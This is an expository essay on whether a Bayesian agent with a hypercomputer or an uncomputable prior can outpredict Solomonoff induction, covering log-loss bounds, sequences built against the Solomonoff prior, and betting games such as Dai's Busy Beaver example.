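# Can a Bayesian agent with a hypercomputer or an uncomputable prior do better than Solomonoff induction?

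## Bayesian prediction, Solomonoff's prior and the question of hypercomputers

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It is a Bayesian method, so it starts with a prior (the probabilities an agent assigns before any evidence) and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any required precision in finite time, and it gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. No computable forecaster can beat the resulting predictions by more than a constant, so theorists use the method as an ideal standard.

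The computer engineer Wei Dai asked this question in May 2009 on One Logic, a mailing list about logic. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, was replying to Abram Demski, who had objected that Solomonoff's prior assumes the universe is computable. Demski argued that a universal prior should allow for an uncomputable universe because one is conceivable, even if it deserves little credence. Dai agreed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, answered that the prior "isn't trying to assume the universe is computable" but is meant to match any computable probability assignment over the universe. If human reasoning is a computation, then a person's reasoning about uncomputable physics is one too, and its forecasts are already included in Solomonoff's mixture.

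Dai accepted this for ordinary humans, but had second thoughts in June. Merely believing in uncomputable physics does not seem to give anyone an advantage in a prediction game. But a person who could build uncomputable physics into their own mind and "start thinking uncomputable thoughts" might have an uncomputable prior, and that prior might beat Solomonoff's.

The post raised three questions. The first was whether a thinker with this kind of augmentation can win. The second was whether a Bayesian agent may do the same, given that a Bayesian is not supposed to change its prior. Dai's initial answer to that was no. The third was whether an agent that keeps its prior but builds a hypercomputer to consult forms, together with the device, one extended agent with an uncomputable prior. Dai thought "perhaps" but did not pursue the question further.

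### Priors and conditionalisation

Bayesian agents hold degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability, and they revise them by conditionalisation, which means that their new probabilities are the old ones conditional on what they observed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the agent assigns zero probability to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to one, which preserves the ratios among them.

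Suppose a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses about a source that emits bits, based on a coin example in Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). Under hypothesis H, each bit is 1 with probability 2/3, regardless of the earlier bits. Under L, that probability is 1/3. The agent has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so it gives each a probability of 1/2, and the probability that the first bit is 1 is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = ½. If the first bit is 1, the probability of H rises to 2/3, because a 1 was twice as probable under H as under L. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then 5/9. After a second 1, the probability of H is 4/5 and the probability that the third bit is 1 is 3/5.

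A different calculation gives the same figures and is more useful here. Before any bit arrives, the agent averages the two hypotheses into a single probability assignment over strings, ξ(x) = ½H(x) + ½L(x). Then ξ(1) = 1/2 and ξ(11) = 5/18, and dividing the second by the first gives 5/9 again. So the agent's initial mixture fixes its forecast after every history it could observe. Keeping one's prior means continuing to use that function whatever bits arrive, though whether an agent could ever have good reason to stop is disputed.

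H has weight one half in the mixture, so ξ(x) is at least half of H(x) for every string x. One prior dominates another if it gives every sequence at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability, so the mixture dominates H. A forecaster's log score is the running total of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what happened. The fraction limits how far the mixture's log score can fall behind H's, and a fraction of one half gives a limit of one bit.

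A prior this small can also fail badly. If the agent sees 010101…, it never learns the pattern, because neither hypothesis allows for alternation. Its probability for a 1 is 4/9 after each 0 and returns to one half after each 1, forever. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes an establishment view among Bayesians that every prior has this kind of problem: its assumptions suit some circumstances and not others, and nothing justifies them absolutely. Solomonoff's proposal looks like an exception, because its list of hypotheses includes everything a program can express.

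### Programs, the halting problem and oracles

A program is a finite string of symbols, so one can list and number all programs. A universal machine takes a program's number and an input and does what that program would do with that input. Some runs never stop. The halting problem is to determine, for any given program, whether it ever stops, and no program can do this for all programs.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the usual proof that no program can always determine correctly whether program i halts on input j. Suppose such a program D existed. We could then write a program N that takes a number i and runs D to check whether program i halts on input i. If D outputs yes, N loops forever, and if D outputs no, N halts. N is itself a program, so it has a number n. When N runs on input n, it halts exactly when D outputs that it does not. D's output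 is therefore wrong in this case, so D cannot exist.

If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it until it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never halt.

An oracle is an idealised source of correct answers to a fixed class of questions, and a halting oracle answers questions about whether programs halt. Turing introduced oracles into mathematics in 1939, adding only that an oracle "cannot be a machine", a remark quoted in the article *Alan Turing*. Oracles are used to ask what would be computable if certain answers were available. Even with a halting oracle, some problems remain unsolvable, because the proof above also applies to programs that may consult the oracle and shows that none of them can solve the halting problem for all such programs.

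A hypercomputer, by contrast, is a device that computes something no ordinary computer program can. Bédard gives the example of a Zeno machine, which spends half a unit of time on its first operation, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after, and so on, completing infinitely many operations in one unit. It could determine whether any program halts by running the program and raising a flag if it stopped. Bédard sets the machine aside on physical grounds. Dai's question assumes, for the sake of argument, that physics permits some kind of hypercomputer.

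### Solomonoff's prior

Picture a universal machine that reads bits from one tape and writes bits on another, without ever going back to erase. Feed it coin flips. Solomonoff's prior, M, gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes it as a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over the programs p whose output begins with x.

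Coin flips produce a given ten-bit program about once in a thousand tries and a given twenty-bit program about once in a million, so short programs contribute most to the sum. The sum includes only programs that need their last bit to print x. Solomonoff points out in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that it would otherwise count some inputs twice. To forecast, we conditionalise as before, so the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

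M is also a mixture of the same kind as ξ, up to a constant factor. Its hypotheses include every computable probability assignment, so the biased coins are there, and so are the alternating sequence and the digits of π. Each has a weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is its description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Dominance follows just as it did with two hypotheses. For every computable probability assignment μ and every string x,

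M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x),

again up to a constant factor, which depends on the choice of universal machine. That dependence is not harmless. Sterkenburg notes that for any given sequence, one can choose two universal machines so that the probabilities they assign to it differ by as large a ratio as one likes, and the arbitrariness of the choice is a standing complaint against the theory.

Some programs print x and then either stop or keep computing without printing anything more. They add to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) and M(x1) sum to less than M(x). M is therefore a semimeasure, a probability assignment that may lose some probability as a sequence grows.

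No program can reliably filter out the silent programs, because it would have to tell a machine that has stopped printing for good from one that will print again, which is a form of the halting problem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, examined the prior that results from removing them and found that, for some universal machines at least, it is harder to compute than M. Sterkenburg sees semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity. No program can list all the computable probability measures and nothing else, but a program can list the wider class that includes the leaky ones, and that class has a universal element.

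Solomonoff's own remedy was to normalise M, rescaling it at each step so that the probabilities of the possible next bits add to one. If M(x) = 0.010, M(x0) = 0.002 and M(x1) = 0.006, then M gives probability 0.2 to a 0 and 0.6 to a 1, and the remaining 0.2 is lost. Normalising changes these to 0.25 and 0.75, which keeps their ratio. It never lowers the probability of a string, so normalised M keeps M's dominance.

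### What the prior can learn

The main result about M is a convergence theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Let a computable source μ generate the bits. At each step, take the difference between the probability M gives to a 0 and the probability μ gives to it, and square it. Hutter states the theorem for the expected sum of these squares over the whole infinite sequence:

expected total squared error ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ) + a constant.

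For a source with a description of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, ignoring the constant. On average, then, M's forecast is off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 35,000 of infinitely many steps. The errors must therefore approach zero, and this holds without giving M any information about which computable source is producing the data.

The deterministic case shows why. Suppose the sequence is the binary expansion of π, and a program of k bits prints it. That program guarantees that M gives every initial stretch of π a probability of at least 2^(−k). The probability of a stretch is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each conditional on the bits before it. An infinite product of numbers no greater than one can stay above a fixed positive value only if the factors approach one, so the probability M gives the correct next bit approaches one.

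The theorem applies only when the source is computable, and Demski's objection concerns that condition. Yudkowsky's reply relies on dominance, which holds for every string, whatever its source. Sterkenburg distinguishes the same two defences. The first is that a predictor is universal because it converges to the truth for every computable source. This assumes that nature generates only computable sequences, which is hard to assess. The second is that a predictor is universal because it does about as well as any forecaster people could devise. This restricts forecasters rather than nature, which seems more plausible, since the prediction methods people can develop are presumably computable.

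Dai's thinker with a hypercomputer directly challenges that presumption. If forecasters can also be uncomputable, dominance over the computable ones is no longer enough to establish which forecaster predicts best.

### The prior is itself uncomputable

M covers all computable hypotheses but is not itself computable. Leike and Hutter give a short proof. If M were computable, a program could calculate M's forecast at each step and print whichever bit was no more likely than the other under M. M would assign the first t bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero. But the sequence would be computable, so by dominance its probability could never fall below some fixed positive number, a contradiction.

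The argument works against any computable forecaster that is meant to learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg traces it to Hilary Putnam, who used a version in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction.

A program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−program length) to a total whenever one finishes printing x. The total never falls and it tends to M(x), but we can't tell how far it still has to rise. Forecasts are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can move either way while both rise. Leike and Hutter proved that these conditional probabilities are limit computable and no better. This means a program's guesses settle on the right value, but there is no way to tell when they have settled. The same is true of normalised M. A later paper, *On the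 Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), compares this to an algorithm that one can interrupt at any time for a preliminary answer, which will be close to correct if the algorithm has run for long enough.

Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wanted to use M would have to interrupt it at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting forecaster is computable, and Putnam's argument defeats it. If no computable rule decides, the method can't be used in practice.

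With a halting oracle, an agent can compute M(x) to any precision. To learn whether M(x) is greater than some fraction q, it writes a program that adds up contributions to M(x) and halts once the total passes q, then uses the oracle to check whether that program halts. If q is always the midpoint of the remaining range, each check halves that range, so ten checks locate M(x) to within a thousandth. The forecast is the ratio of two such values, so the agent can compute it to any precision too.

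An agent that ran Solomonoff induction exactly would already need powers that no ordinary computer has. Being uncomputable is not enough for a prior to beat Solomonoff's prior M, because M is itself uncomputable. But the agent would use its oracle only to add up the contributions of ordinary programs, which cannot query an oracle themselves. A prior whose hypotheses could query an oracle would be stronger, and Demski pointed out in the 2009 thread that some uncomputable priors dominate Solomonoff's.

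## A computable forecaster against Solomonoff's prior on an uncomputable sequence

Suppose a person and a Solomonoff predictor forecast the same sequence of bits, which no program generates. The person's reasoning is computable, and the predictor uses M exactly. Before each bit, both state their probabilities for a 0 and a 1. Each forecaster's log loss then grows by −log₂ of the probability they gave to the bit that came. A probability of 1/2 adds one bit of loss, 1/4 adds two, and 1 adds none.

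The person cannot beat Solomonoff's prior by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the game lasts. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not establish this bound, because it assumes a computable source. The bound has a short proof, which Yudkowsky called "relatively trivial" in the thread that Dai began.

### The bound on log loss

A forecaster's total loss depends only on the probability it gave to the whole string. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 to the three bits that arrived. The separate losses are 1, 0.415 and 2 bits, which add up to 3.415. The probability of the whole string is the product, 3/32, and −log₂(3/32) is also 3.415. The total loss of a forecaster ν on a string x is therefore −log₂ ν(x), and M's is −log₂ M(x).

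By dominance, M(x) is never much smaller than ν's own contribution to the mixture:

M(x) ≥ c × 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x).

Here K(ν) is ν's description length, and the positive constant c does not depend on ν or x. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives the bound:

log loss of M on x ≤ log loss of ν on x + K(ν) + log₂(1/c).

This derivation doesn't depend on the source of x. It doesn't average over sequences either, so the bound holds for every sequence. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, let an adversary choose every bit, and the bound still holds.

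A forecaster with a 200-bit program predicts the first million bits of an uncomputable sequence. In each round it gives one of the two bits a probability of 0.8, and it is right 800,000 times. It loses 0.32 bits on each success and 2.32 bits on each failure, about 721,900 bits in total. Solomonoff's prior, M, then loses at most about 722,100 bits, plus a constant. The extra 200 bits average 0.0002 bits per round, and the allowance is still 200 bits after a billion rounds. A forecaster that always gave each bit a probability of 0.5 would lose a million bits, so M beats it by at least nearly 278,000 bits, less the constant, even though the sequence is uncomputable.

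Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, writes the bound as a product with one factor per round. Each factor is M's probability for the bit that arrived, divided by the rival's probability for that bit. Against a 200-bit rival, the product never falls below about 2^(−200). M can fall behind in some rounds and catch up in others, so in general the bound limits M's net shortfall, not the number of bad rounds. If the rival is always certain and always right, M can never catch up, so it can give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less in at most 200 rounds, again ignoring the constant.

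Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) shows that weighting the hypotheses differently does essentially nothing to shrink the penalty K(ν), as long as a short program can approximate the new weights from below. Anyone who has such weights can use them to describe a hypothesis of weight w in about log₂(1/w) bits. K(ν) is the length of the shortest description, so it exceeds log₂(1/w) by at most a constant.

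### A sequence that always goes against M

One can define a sequence from M by making each bit the one to which M gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. This rule determines every bit, but no program can generate the sequence. If a program could, the probability M gives to the correct bit would approach one, but here it never exceeds one half.

In Yudkowsky's version of this case, ladies and tigers are placed behind doors so that the decision-maker always chooses wrongly. If the players had to name each bit instead of giving a probability, the Solomonoff predictor would be wrong in every round. Under the log score, its forecasts do almost as well as giving each bit a probability of 1/2.

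Coin flipping loses exactly one bit per round. If M gives the arriving bit a probability of 1/2 − d, where d is zero or more, it loses 1 − log₂(1 − 2d) bits. That is never less than one, so the gap between M and the coin can only grow. But coin flipping is a computable way to forecast, so the bound applies to it, and the gap can never exceed the coin's description length plus the constant. Suppose these come to 20 bits. M then has a fixed budget for bad forecasts over the whole infinite game:

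| Probability M gives to the bit that arrives | Extra loss in such a round | Most rounds in which this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | at least 1 bit | 20 |
| 0.4 or less | at least 0.32 bits | 62 |
| 0.49 or less | at least 0.029 bits | 686 |
| 0.499 or less | at least 0.0029 bits | 6,924 |

The probability M gives the arriving bit therefore approaches one half. The other bit gets at least as much, and the two probabilities cannot sum to more than one, so its probability also approaches one half. After a million rounds, the coin's total loss is 1,000,000 bits and M's is between 1,000,000 and 1,000,020 bits.

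We can also see this in the mixture's weights. Whenever M gives the arriving bit a probability below one half, the coin-flipping hypothesis has forecast that bit better than M, so conditionalisation raises its weight. The hypotheses that pulled M's forecast below one half together lose weight.

Aaronson remarks that M will falsely treat this sequence as random, even in the limit. No computable forecaster can do much better. Since M loses at least a million bits in a million rounds, a rival with a 200-bit program must lose at least 999,800 bits, minus the constant. Knowing the rule that generates the sequence doesn't help, because applying it requires calculating M's forecasts, which no program can do.

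### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

Yudkowsky's reply to Dai suggests reading each hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture M as a method of making forecasts. The mixture then has to include the way a person calculates forecasts, but it need not include the world itself. On the more natural reading, where each hypothesis is a possible world, M seems to assume that the world is computable.

Sterkenburg compares this defence to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will work, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. The bound proves the corresponding claim for M, that M has a low loss on any sequence where some computable forecaster has a low loss.

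Ebtekar and colleagues also prefer to place restrictions on the rival predictors rather than on the world. They argue that we cannot be sure the world has any particular structure, but we know something about which predictors are available to us. They add that this kind of guarantee is specific to log loss, which lets an uncertain forecaster hedge by moving its prediction towards one half.

Dai accepted the bound with one reservation. A person can express a belief in notation they cannot evaluate, such as a probability of 1/BB(100), where BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. On the sequence built against M, an ordinary person could write "probability 1 for whichever bit M considers less likely" in every round, if the rules allowed it, and a referee with an oracle could score it. The person would lose nothing, while M would lose at least one bit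 per round. The bound therefore requires both that the player is computable and that a program can turn the player's forecasts into numbers.

Demski suggested treating such beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities, because the person can prove some facts about them but cannot work out their values. Such beliefs don't help in an ordinary forecasting game, where players have to state a number to some precision.

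### What the guarantee is worth

M's guarantee is relative to computable forecasters, so if they all do badly, M may do equally badly, as it does on the sequence built against it. The defence in terms of methods of reasoning shows that a computable person has no better method to switch to, but it doesn't show that the forecasts will be good.

The penalty K(ν) can also be large enough to make the bound useless. For any million-bit string, some computable forecaster predicts it perfectly because its program contains the string. For a typical string, that program is about a million bits long, so the bound guarantees only that M does about as well as coin flipping. More realistically, a specialist's method may rely on a large body of background knowledge that M lacks.

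Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give a finer bound, showing that M's excess loss is at most the information that the rival's code contains about the data, plus a constant. To measure this information, they compare M with a relative universal prior, which is built like M but from programs that may consult an oracle. The oracle here is the rival's code, and the information is the number of bits by which access to it reduces the loss. A rival's code might contain infinitely many random digits unrelated to the sequence. Its description length would then be infinite, but the rival would still gain almost nothing over M.

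Real agents cannot use M and must use a computable approximation, for which the constant bound no longer holds. Putnam's argument gives a computable sequence in which every bit is one the approximation gave a probability of at most one half. A program only slightly longer than the approximation's own can predict that sequence with certainty. After a million rounds, the approximation has lost at least a million bits and the other program has lost none. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that some approximations still compete well against programs that are both short and fast. However, the running time of these approximations grows exponentially with the length of the competing program, by a factor of about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^60 for a 200-bit one.

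Sterkenburg also discusses a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. When critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, the standard answer from defenders of Solomonoff induction is that the different versions of M almost surely converge as data accumulate. Their standard answer to the objection that M is uncomputable is that we can approximate it. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers at once, because computable approximations need not converge with one another.

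Suppose we use Putnam's argument to build a sequence against one approximation, P, and a second approximation, Q, includes the program for that sequence. The probability Q gives to the correct next bit approaches one, while P's never rises above one half, so the two agents disagree forever despite having the same evidence. A defender could require all approximations to include the same hypotheses, but any computable prior leaves out some computable sequences, so every agent would then rule out the same ones.

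Neth's dilemma applies to agents without hypercomputers. An agent with a halting oracle could calculate M's forecasts to any precision, so it would not need a cruder approximation. But if physics permits such devices, a rival might have one too, and then the bound may not hold.

### Where the bound fails against a hypercomputer

The derivation uses the rival's computability only once, to give ν a positive weight in the mixture. Given that weight, the rest follows by arithmetic for any source. A rival that uses a halting oracle may have no ordinary program, and then it has no finite K(ν) and no guaranteed positive weight in M.

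With a halting oracle, a rival can predict a sequence built against M. It calculates M's two forecasts with increasing precision until it finds a bit with a probability below one half, which must exist because the forecasts sum to less than one. If the source chooses its bits by the same procedure, which avoids having to recognise exact ties, the rival knows every bit in advance. The rival then loses nothing while M loses more than one bit per round, so no constant bounds the difference. In the terms of Ebtekar and colleagues, the oracle's answers contain about a million bits of information about the first million bits of the sequence, and this amount grows with the length of the game.

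An uncomputable rival can still lack this advantage. Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* (2003) states that M dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. Many of these are uncomputable, including the versions of M for other universal machines, but none can beat M by more than a constant. To do so, a rival needs a prior outside this class.

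Some limit computable priors do better than Solomonoff's prior M, including one that puts all its probability on a sequence constructed to make M predict badly. An ordinary program can approximate such a prior, but it would have to run for a very long time to gain a large advantage over M. Ebtekar and colleagues show that once the program's estimates have settled, it can beat M by k bits more than its own length only if it has run for roughly as long as the slowest k-bit program that eventually halts. That time grows faster than any computable function of k. Among Turing machines with five states, the slowest one to halt takes 47,176,870 steps, and a known six-state machine halts only after a number of steps far too large to write out in ordinary notation.

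The advantage also depends on the data. If a computable source μ generates the bits, no forecaster has a lower expected loss than μ, and M's expected loss exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) plus a constant. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that even an uncomputable rival can beat M by at most that much on average. For its advantage to grow without limit, the rival needs both a hypercomputer and a source with uncomputable features that the hypercomputer can help predict.

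This limits what we can achieve by reading hypotheses as methods. That reading was meant to free Solomonoff induction from assumptions about physics, but reasoners are physical, so what they can calculate depends on the laws of physics. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short program, even with access to random bits, cannot be expected to produce code with much information about the data. To conclude that nobody could design a predictor that substantially beats theirs, they explicitly assume the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that every physical process is computable. Dai's question supposes that this thesis is false.

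If the Solomonoff predictor gets the same oracle, and its mixture includes the programs that consult it, the rival again has a finite description length and the constant bound holds again. But Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that, for any deterministic oracle, the forecasts of such a prior are not computable even with that oracle. One can therefore construct another sequence that the stronger prior predicts badly, and predicting that sequence requires an even stronger oracle.

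## Betting games in which the Solomonoff predictor loses

M's guarantee against computable rivals applies to its forecasts, but agents usually have to act on their forecasts too. When two acts look almost equally good, a tiny error in a probability can lead to the wrong choice. In June 2009, Dai described games that exploit this and argued that a computable player can finish infinitely far ahead of an agent that uses M.

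### Forced guessing

In the simplest game, each player guesses the next bit, winning a dollar for a correct guess and losing a dollar for a wrong one. The Solomonoff predictor guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability, or 1 if there is a tie. Each bit in the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor loses a dollar every round.

Now suppose one rival always names 0 and another always names 1. Whenever one wins a dollar, the other loses a dollar, so their scores always sum to zero. At any moment, then, at least one of them has a score of zero or more, though which one may change.

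Dai used only the rival that always names 0. It gains two dollars on the predictor each time a 0 appears. The sequence must contain infinitely many 0s, because a program could print any sequence that eventually contained only 1s, and no program can print this one.

We can use the bound on log loss to estimate the rivals' final totals. Suppose a forecaster estimates the share of 0s from the bits so far, and its description length and the constant come to 20 bits. M loses at least one bit per round on this sequence, so the forecaster must lose at least 999,980 bits in a million rounds. It would lose less than that if the share of 0s differed from one half by more than about 0.37 percentage points. Both rivals therefore finish within about 7,500 dollars of zero, while the predictor loses a million dollars. Under the log score, M would trail a forecaster that gives each bit a probability of one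 half by at most a few bits on the same sequence.

The difference arises because a forced guess discards the predictor's uncertainty. A forecast of 0.500001 leads to the same guess as a forecast of 0.99.

Yudkowsky did not think the game was fair. He suggested that Dai was assuming the environment is a superintelligent adversary, strictly more intelligent than the player. He argued that in "non-exceptional situations" a proof that limits errors of belief should also limit errors of decision. Results of this kind exist for computable sources. Dai quoted a paper by Hutter that bounds the Solomonoff predictor's expected number of wrong guesses in terms of the number made by a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

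For uncomputable sources, Yudkowsky's reply requires a reason to think adversarial ones are rare. That would take a prior over uncomputable worlds, which M does not provide. Coin flips would almost never produce any given infinite sequence, so the fact that they would almost never produce the one built against M doesn't show that adversarial sources are rare. Dai had also opened the thread with a version of Berry's paradox that seems to rule out a prior covering every world we can describe. Yudkowsky's judgement may still be right, but nobody in the thread had a way to justify it formally.

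However, any deterministic guesser has the same problem in this game as M. With or without a halting oracle, it is wrong every time on some sequence, and one of the two constant rivals will again be at zero or above.

### Randomised guessing

A player can avoid this trap by guessing at random, as long as the source cannot predict the random choices. In one method, called multiplicative weights, the player gives each rival strategy a weight, and the weights initially sum to one. In each round it picks a strategy with probability proportional to its weight and copies that strategy's guess. It then multiplies the weight of every strategy that guessed wrongly by 1 − ε, where ε is a small number.

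If the player has probability p of guessing wrongly in some round, the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − εp, which is at most e^(−εp). So if the player expects L mistakes over the whole game, the final total weight is at most e^(−εL). But the total can't be less than the weight of any single strategy, and a strategy that starts with weight w and makes m mistakes ends with w(1 − ε)^m. Combining these facts gives, for any ε up to one half:

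L ≤ (1 + ε)m + ln(1/w)/ε.

Suppose the player gives "always 0" and "always 1" a weight of one half each and sets ε to 0.001. In a million rounds, the better of the two makes at most 500,000 mistakes, and the player expects to make at most 500 + 693 = 1,193 more. Each extra mistake costs two dollars, so on the sequence where the Solomonoff predictor lost a million dollars, this player expects to lose at most about $2,400.

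A player's regret is its total loss minus that of the best strategy in hindsight. If ε is tuned to the length of the game, the expected regret of multiplicative weights grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a similar bound for EXP3, an algorithm that is given only the payoff of the action it chose. With two actions and a million rounds, the EXP3 bound is a regret of about 3,100 mistakes.

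The rival strategies can also be arbitrary programs. If a 200-bit program has weight 2^(−200), the formula limits the player's expected regret against it to about 23,500 mistakes in a million rounds. In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, Poland and Hutter (2005) constructed a randomised player that weights all programs by length and sees only its own payoffs. Its average loss per round is eventually no worse than that of any computable strategy on the history that actually occurs, but the bound on how long this takes grows exponentially with the length of the rival program. They note that a good 500-bit strategy would have weight 2^(−500), which is indistinguishable from zero in practice.

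Randomisation cannot reduce the regret to a constant. If the bits come from fair coin flips, every player makes 500,000 mistakes on average in a million rounds. Whichever constant strategy turns out better, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, makes about 399 fewer on average. This gap doubles if the game is four times as long.

### Why the log score allows a constant bound

The mathematician Vladimir Vovk identified the property that separates the two games, which he called mixability. Suppose a player has given weights wᵢ to several strategies, and choose a positive number η. For each possible outcome, calculate a benchmark:

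−(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ e^(−η × lossᵢ).

The benchmark is a kind of average of the strategies' losses that favours the smaller ones. A loss is mixable if, for some η, the player always has a move that loses no more than the benchmark, whatever the outcome. After each round, the player multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss). Adding up the benchmarks over the game shows that the player's total loss exceeds that of a strategy with initial weight w by at most (1/η) ln(1/w). For N strategies with equal weights, this is the constant (1/η) ln N given in *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014). *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) describes a converse, also proved by Vovk, that constant regret is achievable only for mixable losses.

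Suppose two strategies have equal weights, and one is certain that the next bit is 0 while the other is certain that it is 1. Under the log score, with natural logarithms and η = 1, the benchmark is ln 2, or one bit, for either outcome. A forecast of one half loses exactly that much. In general, the player can meet the benchmark by averaging the strategies' forecasts, as a Bayesian mixture does.

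In forced guessing, a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct guess has a loss of 0. With η = 1, the benchmark for the same two strategies is about 0.38. No guess can guarantee an expected loss that low, because naming a bit loses 1 if the other bit arrives, and even a random guess has an expected loss of at least one half for one of the two outcomes. Reducing η raises the benchmark towards one half, but never to it. Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves that absolute loss, the expected loss of a random guess in this game, is not mixable, and that logistic loss, a form of log loss, is mixable.

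### The Busy Beaver game

On 12 June, Dai proposed an example he considered more natural, with no superintelligent adversary. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones, BB(2) ones, BB(4) ones, BB(8) ones and so on, with a 0 after each run. BB(n), the Busy Beaver function, is the largest number of 1s that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can leave on an initially blank tape before halting. BB(1) is 1, BB(2) is 4 and BB(4) is 13, so the first three 0s are at positions 2, 7 and 21. The next 0 comes after BB(8) ones, a number too large to write out in ordinary notation.

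In each round, the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever the bit is. Dai's human player knows how the sequence is defined and bets on 1 in every round except perhaps the first few.

Always betting on 1 provably beats always betting on 0 eventually. Over a run of more than 2^100 rounds (about 1.3 × 10^30), the small payments add up to more than the single payment of 1 at the end. Every run from BB(8) onwards is far longer than this, so the lead grows without limit.

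No small program can work out when the next 0 is due. Suppose a program with fewer than 16 states could start with BB(16) and calculate a number larger than BB(32). Attaching it to the 16-state machine that writes BB(16) ones would, leaving aside some technicalities, produce a machine with fewer than 32 states that writes more than BB(32) ones, which is impossible. A computable strategy can still hit the right round by betting on 0 very often, but in later runs the payments it gives up will exceed the 1 it wins. This supports Dai's claim that, after the first few runs, no computable strategy does better than always betting on 1.

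It is less clear how an agent using M would do. It bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100). Dai argued that once the agent has seen a run of BB(2^n) ones, the history already contains that number, so a hypothesis that places the next 0 at position 2 × BB(2^n) needs only a few extra bits. M should therefore give a 0 at that position a probability above 2^(−100), and the agent would wrongly bet on it. Dai listed other such positions, including 3 × BB(2^n)² + 4. If the agent makes mistakes like this after every run, it gives up 2^(−100) infinitely often and falls infinitely far behind.

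A result in Hutter's 2007 paper gives Dai's argument some support. After n ones and no zeros, M gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the description length of n. The probability is therefore higher when n has a short description, as 2^20 does. But Hutter's lower bound for other sequences also uses the full description length of the position. At position 2 × BB(2^n), that length keeps growing with n, so the bound falls towards zero. Dai's argument requires a bound based on the description length given the history.

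A later theorem, from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), shows that M eventually stops making the mistakes Dai listed. It applies to any computable rule that, for every possible history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If all the rule's predictions for the actual sequence are correct, the probability that normalised M gives to the predicted bits approaches one.

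In Dai's game, the rule can predict 1 until the current run's length reaches g of the previous run's length, where g is any computable function, and then abstain. BB(2^(n+1)) eventually exceeds any computable function of BB(2^n), so the rule is always correct if it also abstains during the first few runs. M's probability for a 0 in the rounds the rule covers therefore eventually stays below 2^(−100). With a fast-growing g, one such rule covers all of Dai's examples. Many programs in M print the same history and continue with 1s, and they gain weight relative to the programs that print a 0 at a particular position. Dai considers how few extra bits it takes to specify that 0, but not this shift in weight.

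The proof by Lattimore and colleagues relies on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public proof of that result, but proved convergence by a different method in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. They showed that M's squared errors on the predicted bits have a finite sum. So for each rule, M gives the wrong bit a probability above 2^(−100) only finitely many times. Their upper bound on this number grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program.

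This doesn't settle whether the agent's total loss is finite, because there are infinitely many choices of g and the agent could keep making mistakes in rounds beyond any one of them. The theorem also excludes rules that may run forever without responding, and Lattimore and colleagues suspected that it fails for them. So Dai's claim that the human wins by an infinite margin is supported by an argument but has not been proved.

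Any such loss must grow slowly. Each time the agent wrongly bets on 0, it gives up a payment of 2^(−100), and M's log loss increases by at least 1.44 × 2^(−100) bits. M's total log loss is at most the length of the shortest program that prints the history, so the agent gives up at most 0.69 times that length in total. This limit grows roughly as the number of states, 2^n, while the human's winnings grow as BB(2^n).

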